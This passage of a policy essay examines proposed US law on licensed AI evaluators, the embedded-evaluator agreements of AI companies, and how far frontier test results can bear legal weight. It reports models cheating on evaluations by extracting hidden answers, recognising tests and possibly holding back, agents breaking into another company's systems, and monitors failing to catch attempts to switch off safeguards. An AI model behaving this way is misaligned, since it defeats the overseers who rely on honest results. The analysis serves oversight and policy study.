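An IVO would have access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months, sending the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not keep a bad report from the government. Three steps would follow:

1. Within 14 days the developer tells the IVO what it will do about the recommended corrections.
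2. Within another seven days the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
3. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes its own summary and a redacted copy of the report.

A developer that failed to meet its obligations could be fined up to $1 million a day. But the bill lists no penalty for a developer that answers on time and declines to make the corrections. The Under Secretary's regulations could add a penalty, because they must cover when corrective action is mandatory. Without such a rule, an IVO's finding would be advice that the developer must answer but need not follow, like the Low Pay Commission's.

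The yearly audit could have a more direct legal effect, even though its question is easier to answer. The bill requires large developers to follow their published frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. An auditor who reports a departure from a framework therefore gives the Attorney General evidence of a violation, although the government would still have to prove it in court. Developers could reduce this risk by promising less in their frameworks, as long as they still met the regulatory minimum.

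Developers could redact the public copy of an IVO's report to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. The federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad.

### The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers

If an IVO concludes that a poorly protected model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company, but does not have to act on the referral or explain a decision not to. The power to stop a model would belong entirely to the Secretary, a political appointee, who may also act without a referral and must consult the Under Secretary but can ignore the advice.

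A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new written finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violator could go to prison for up to ten years.

The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. The Secretary would have 30 days to decide and would have to justify the order with evidence, but would also choose the hearing officer. Courts could not review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. They could then overturn it only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

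No federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model in any other way on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a clause might have limited the government's use of export controls against Anthropic's models in 2026, or it might have made no difference, because it would not apply if officials gave a different reason.

### Too few assessors, and the case for government review

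The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. This protects developers from having to hire an organisation that does not exist. But the duty would never begin if no licensed IVO had capacity, so an Under Secretary who opposed the system could block it by licensing nobody. The Medicare law named a substitute for its empty board, but the FRONTIER Act does not name one for IVOs.

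The bill would have the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, report each year on the market for IVOs. The report would cover how many there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and what threatens their independence. It would only advise Congress, but it would come from outside the Commerce Department, so the Under Secretary would not be the only judge of the system.

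The shortage of skilled evaluators is one threat to their independence. King hopes that engineers who used to work at AI companies will staff the IVOs, because few other people have the skills. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors in either direction. A long cooling-off period would protect independence but keep out many of the people with the necessary skills.

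The bill places only a light burden on small developers, so it does not obviously protect the largest ones from competition. A growing company would face the full cost only after passing $5 billion in revenue, though it would then have as little as 90 days to hire an IVO. The first few IVOs might benefit more than the largest developers, since they could gain the kind of advantage over newcomers that officially recognised credit rating agencies have.

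The leading AI companies have tried to influence the law. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, backed parts of the bill in September. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked in the autumn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, called it a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

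Congress could instead require a government agency to review the models itself, as the European Commission already can. A government reviewer does not depend on the developer for business, and the developer cannot choose a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues argue against relying entirely on governments because governments may lack the expertise, staff and speed. There is also a political objection, since the administration has banned the publication of CAISI's assessments. An IVO's report would be harder to suppress, because the developer must publish a version of it and state attorneys general can receive copies.

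As a third option, the government could assign IVOs to developers at random and pay the IVOs from a levy on the industry. This would remove a developer's influence over which IVO assesses it, without having officials do the assessment.

### State laws and the federal ban on new ones

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, the law lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to publish the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. The law does not make any outside evaluator's findings binding. The report credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but says California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

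Two other California bills concerned the evaluators themselves. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given developers a defence against lawsuits by people harmed by their models. A favourable finding would therefore have affected the legal claims of injured people who had no part in the assessment, while an unfavourable one would only have denied the developer that defence. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors, which would have controlled who could do the work without making their findings binding.

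The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce the federal rules in court. But if the Commerce Department licensed no IVOs, a state could not impose its own requirements instead.

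### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In autumn 2026, companies agreed to outside evaluation that no law required. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that broke the pledge would face criticism but no penalty.

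Negotiations over publication were harder than the promises suggested. As late as 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what*. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI denied seeking a right to approve whole reports.

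On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work with employee-like access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

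METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

This improves on METR's earlier agreements, some of which required METR to submit reports to companies for approval. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies could not veto the report, but each could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its confidential information. Readers could not have known whether a company had withdrawn to avoid embarrassment.

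Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. Those in the middle tier see less than METR but may publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier while it reviews what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. A trial period is reasonable for an organisation that has never handled such secrets, but it also lets Anthropic see how critical an evaluator is before granting it the right to publish freely.

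According to Clubic, Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that bank examiners work for an authority that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot remove them. The teams also differ in size. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argued that six people could not audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

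### Payment and other business

Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially, but it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for the first phase of its evaluation work. Anthropic has said publicly that government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work, according to Clubic.

Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture's AI subsidiary, Faculty, leads the evaluation work. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The signatories compete with Accenture for this role, but their argument is sound because a consulting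 firm that sells its clients Anthropic's models could lose much more from a damning report than its evaluation fee.

METR says it takes no money from the large AI companies, although they give it free access to models. By August 2026, it reported having raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Critics including David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, still doubt its independence from Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement. Disclosing its funding cannot answer that objection. METR's published work is better evidence, including a March 2026 test in which one of its staff found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents. A critic could reply that people who share a movement's assumptions may find technical faults without examining its larger judgements.

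### OpenAI's November agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, which Mowshowitz describes in detail, quoting OpenAI and the assessors:

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restrictions on using what employees tell them |
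| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings to monitor and correct training | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows how a contract can protect confidential information without letting the company hide bad news. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. The rule on interviews is stricter. Apollo may publish something an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report a refusal to confirm.

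These agreements fall short of what Altman promised in September. The assessors have no access to the company's internal chat system, can talk only to certain employees and will stay for weeks or months. None of them is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asked for less than Altman had promised. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode considered them a reasonable first step. They may well produce useful findings. In October, METR and Redwood Research published weaknesses that two of their staff had found in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks.

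Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They had worked closely on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The stated reason for their dismissal was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissal was justified. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly.

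The dismissals could weaken the evaluations regardless of why they happened. An embedded evaluator depends on employees to point out problems. An employee who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs over information shared with outsiders will probably say less, even in an approved interview.

### Two proposals for independence

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover whole companies, including how they use models internally and make safety decisions. To protect auditors' independence, they propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors so that their payment does not depend on the company. Companies could correct factual errors but not influence conclusions.

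One framework defines four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust. The best current practice reaches only the first level. At the fourth, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Readers of an embedded evaluator's report could use such a scale to judge how far to rely on a reassuring conclusion.

The paper also recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that could withdraw accreditation. Because the SEC controls that board's membership and budget, a body built on the same model might not be independent of government. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who know the practical obstacles well and would gain work from the audits it recommends.

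*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control of the computers, data, money and model access that an evaluation needs. An evaluator has infrastructure authority only if a provider cannot withdraw those resources at its own discretion.

They applied this distinction to 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by national AI safety institutes. In one joint test, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and checked Kiswahili data, but there is no record that they ran the models. Evaluators who had design authority without infrastructure authority never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and includes no evaluator embedded in an AI company, but the distinction fits METR's position at Anthropic, where METR controls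 its methods and conclusions and Anthropic controls the building, hardware and access.

An IVO would be better placed, because the law would oblige the developer to give it access. But the bill does not restrict a developer's freedom to replace its IVO after a critical report. Replacing the IVO would not hide the report, which the government would already have, but the next IVO would know that its predecessor was replaced after criticizing the developer.

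### One finding under three arrangements

Suppose an evaluator finds on 1 March that a company's monitoring system misses a third of a new model's simulated attempts to switch off its own safeguards. The company plans to release the model on 22 March.

Under a contract like METR's with Anthropic, the evaluator can publish the finding. The company may redact details that would help someone evade the monitor, if the contract covers such details, and the evaluator can object publicly. Under a contract like SecureBio's, the company can refuse permission to publish, and the public may never hear of the problem. The company can release the model on schedule under either contract.

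If the evaluator is a licensed IVO, the government receives the finding on 1 March. The company has until 15 March to respond, the IVO has until 22 March to judge the response, and the company has until 31 March to publish. The company can therefore release the model on 22 March as planned, nine days before it has to make anything public.

The Secretary could order a stop to the release only if the Secretary concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lapses within 45 days unless a final order replaces it. Congress must receive a copy within three days, but the Secretary has to publish only final orders.

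| Arrangement | Who could suppress the finding | Who could delay it | Who could override it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contract | The company, if it must approve publication; otherwise it can only redact | The company, by disputing access or redactions | The company, by ignoring it |
| IVO licence | Nobody could keep it from the government; the company can redact the public copy | The company, for up to 30 days | The company, unless regulations make the correction mandatory |
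| Government order | The Secretary, by taking no action | The Secretary, who has no deadline for acting on a referral | The Secretary, by withdrawing the order; a court, once it is final |

A faulty monitor might not meet the test for an emergency order. Missing a third of simulated attempts is a good reason to postpone a release, but it does not show that a catastrophe is imminent. Many serious findings would probably also fail the test, and in those cases the IVO can only recommend a correction and the Secretary cannot require one.

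Congress could close the gap by barring a very large developer from releasing a new model until its IVO had accepted the corrections. In this example, the company would have a strong incentive to fix the monitor before 22 March. It would also have a much stronger incentive to hire an IVO that it expected to approve the corrections, so Congress would first need to stop developers from choosing their own IVOs.

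## Whether frontier AI test results can carry legal force

Even an evaluator that no developer chose or paid would lose credibility if it based binding findings on an unreliable test. Anyone harmed by a finding will look for weaknesses in it, so it has to meet three conditions. Another competent evaluator who repeats the test should get about the same result. The developer should be able to see how the evaluator reached the finding and contest it. And the outcome should not depend on a choice that the evaluator could reasonably have made differently.

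No evaluator meets these conditions perfectly, but tests of frontier AI often fall well short of what evaluators in other fields have managed. An engineering college in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again, and NICE publishes its method, hears appeals and had its price threshold in place long before most of the drugs it judged.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs to complete tasks that the model would complete with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it.

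The test uses about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people have attempted most of them against the clock. The model tries each task several times, and METR (2026) fits a curve to its successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 10 hours and *β* is 1, the model completes 80% of 2.5-hour tasks, half of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks.

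GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same software. Cheating means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts. The last column of the table shows the result under a hypothetical law banning the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

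| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Allowed |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Banned |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Banned |

The rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheats would decide the case, and each option is flawed. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might also be able to do the task legitimately. Counting it as success credits the model with an ability it has not shown. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative.

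The burden of proof would matter as much as the scoring rule, because both reported intervals include the 24-hour limit. If the evaluator had to show with 95% confidence that the model was over the limit, the model would be allowed under either rule. If the developer had to show with the same confidence that the model was under the limit, it would be banned under either rule.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so a 24-hour limit would fall in a range the test cannot measure well.

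Legislators could write one scoring rule into the law, which would be fairer than choosing a rule after the results are in. The usual rule counts cheating as failure. But that rule would reward cheating, because a model that cheats more would get a lower score and be more likely to stay under the limit. People would also still have to judge which attempts were cheating, and METR believes that the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

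Alternatively, the law could list several acceptable scoring rules and bind only when they all agree. GPT-5.6 Sol would have exceeded a 4-hour limit on all three estimates, and both reported intervals lie entirely above 4 hours. This approach would take the choice of rule away from the evaluator, but it would leave close cases undecided, and the limits that a test can measure well may be too low to be useful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released months earlier, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours.

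METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but it would be hard to defend as a binding one because it rested partly on figures from the developer. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR says that their review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

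### Choices of method and set-up

Time horizons are uncertain even without cheating. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' estimates by up to a quarter. Leaving out publicly available tasks cuts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to just over 7. In another check, changing the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes lowered its time horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper. A developer's lawyers could easily ridicule a measure that can fall when performance improves.

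Most of the reasonable alternatives gave results inside the published intervals. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing the result by a factor of two in either direction. It matters even more across subjects. METR (2026) found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. A law that set a limit in hours would therefore have to specify the kind of task.

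A precise score can also depend on how the test is set up. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, scored 62.7% when the software connecting it to the games carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep. It scored 99.9% when the software also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. If a law restricted models that scored above 80%, whether it applied to Astra would depend on which set-up was used.

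ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* treats both scores as valid measures of different things. Scores from the common set-up allow models from different companies to be compared on equal terms, while the other score measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. This second score is more relevant to danger because users will have those features. But developers keep improving them, so a score that was accurate at release may soon understate what the model can do.

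A developer's preferred set-up will depend on what the score is for. In July 2026, OpenAI argued for the more generous one in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, and its *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the 99.9% score. If a high score could keep a model off the market, OpenAI would have good reason to argue for the set-up that gave 62.7%.

### Errors in the test itself

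SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model solves a problem if its code passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI created the set in 2024 by having engineers screen out faulty problems from an older set. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these had serious flaws. Some tests, for example, required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned.

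That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If all of them were impossible to solve honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so no honest score would reach a legal limit of 85%. But OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, which the model must have seen in training. The audit did not produce a score corrected for the flawed tests, which made scores too low, and the prior exposure, which made them too high.

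OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. A review that relied mainly on AI agents counted 200 broken tasks out of 731, while one by software engineers counted 249.

The audits also show that careful review can find such errors, and legal force would give developers a strong reason to pay for it. But a developer that wanted to stay under a limit would look only for errors that made its score too high, so somebody else, such as a regulator or a rival, would have to look for errors that made it too low.

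### Models that recognise a test

A test is informative only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. A model that can tell it is being tested may follow rules that it would otherwise break, or perform worse on a dangerous task than it could. Repeating the test would not reveal the problem, because the model could recognise the test every time and produce the same misleading result.

METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test it was in. OpenAI reported more signs of awareness of being tested in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is less worried about current models. He told NPR there was fairly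 strong evidence that they do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

If a model can recognize that it is being tested, its reassuring results lose more credibility than its alarming ones. A model that breaks into a secure computer during a test has shown that it can, provided the evaluator has ruled out cheating. A model that fails may have been unable to break in, or it may have held back. A law could therefore reasonably let a demonstrated danger trigger a restriction without letting a clean result exempt the developer from other checks.

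Those checks would have to use evidence from outside the test. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining incidents inside the company and assessing whether its AI agents could do serious harm there without being caught. This requires much deeper access than a test before release and produces mostly expert judgement, which is harder to turn into a legal limit than a score is.

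### What a law could make binding

A law could require developers only to undergo testing and publish the results. An evaluator that found three possible time horizons for a model, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol, could publish all three and explain the difference. The law could also guarantee evaluators enough time. NPR reported that SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, had four working days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. A standard that several evaluators have adopted says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The main weakness of such a law is that a developer could publish an alarming result and release the model the next day. The evaluator would also have to keep some test questions secret, as the NSA does, which would make its findings harder to challenge.

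A law could also bind a company to its own safety procedures, as the FRONTIER Act would for large developers. Records and interviews can usually settle whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether the right person approved a release, so the finding depends much less on measuring the model. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit conclusions should state their assumptions and lapse when these no longer hold, which would stop a company from relying on an old audit after changing its model. But a company can fully comply with weak procedures, and the measurement problem returns whenever a procedure depends on what a model can do. For example, OpenAI's safety framework has a threshold for models that can improve AI systems, and an auditor deciding whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it would face the same three estimates.

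A finding could instead bind provisionally while the developer appeals and a second evaluator repeats the test. This suits cases where an error would probably come from chance or a faulty task. A retest need not be slow or expensive. METR usually needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, which would fit within the 45 days that a provisional order could last under the FRONTIER Act. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% result cost about $26,000 to produce.

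Retests do not help when both evaluators use the same flawed method or the model recognises both tests. They can also let a dangerous model pass by luck. Suppose such a model has a 20% chance of passing any one retest. If a single pass lifts the order and the developer may try three times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The appeal body should therefore consider all the results, not just the latest.

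The last option is to act on uncertain findings, because waiting for better tests also has risks and they may not arrive in time. METR staff reported in November that AI abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Suppose delaying a release by a month would cost $200 million, but would prevent $10 billion of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. The delay is worth it if the chance of danger is above 2%, and an evaluator does not need a precise time horizon to judge that.

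Nobody knows the real losses, though, and a threshold that low would cause many false alarms. If each delayed model had a 2% chance of being dangerous, about 49 of every 50 delays would turn out to be unnecessary. Each might have been sensible at the time, but the evaluator would soon lose credibility. A government that disliked a company could also nearly always find enough uncertainty to justify a delay. The evaluator could protect its credibility by reporting only how likely the danger is and letting an accountable official decide whether to act, but its finding would then be advice.
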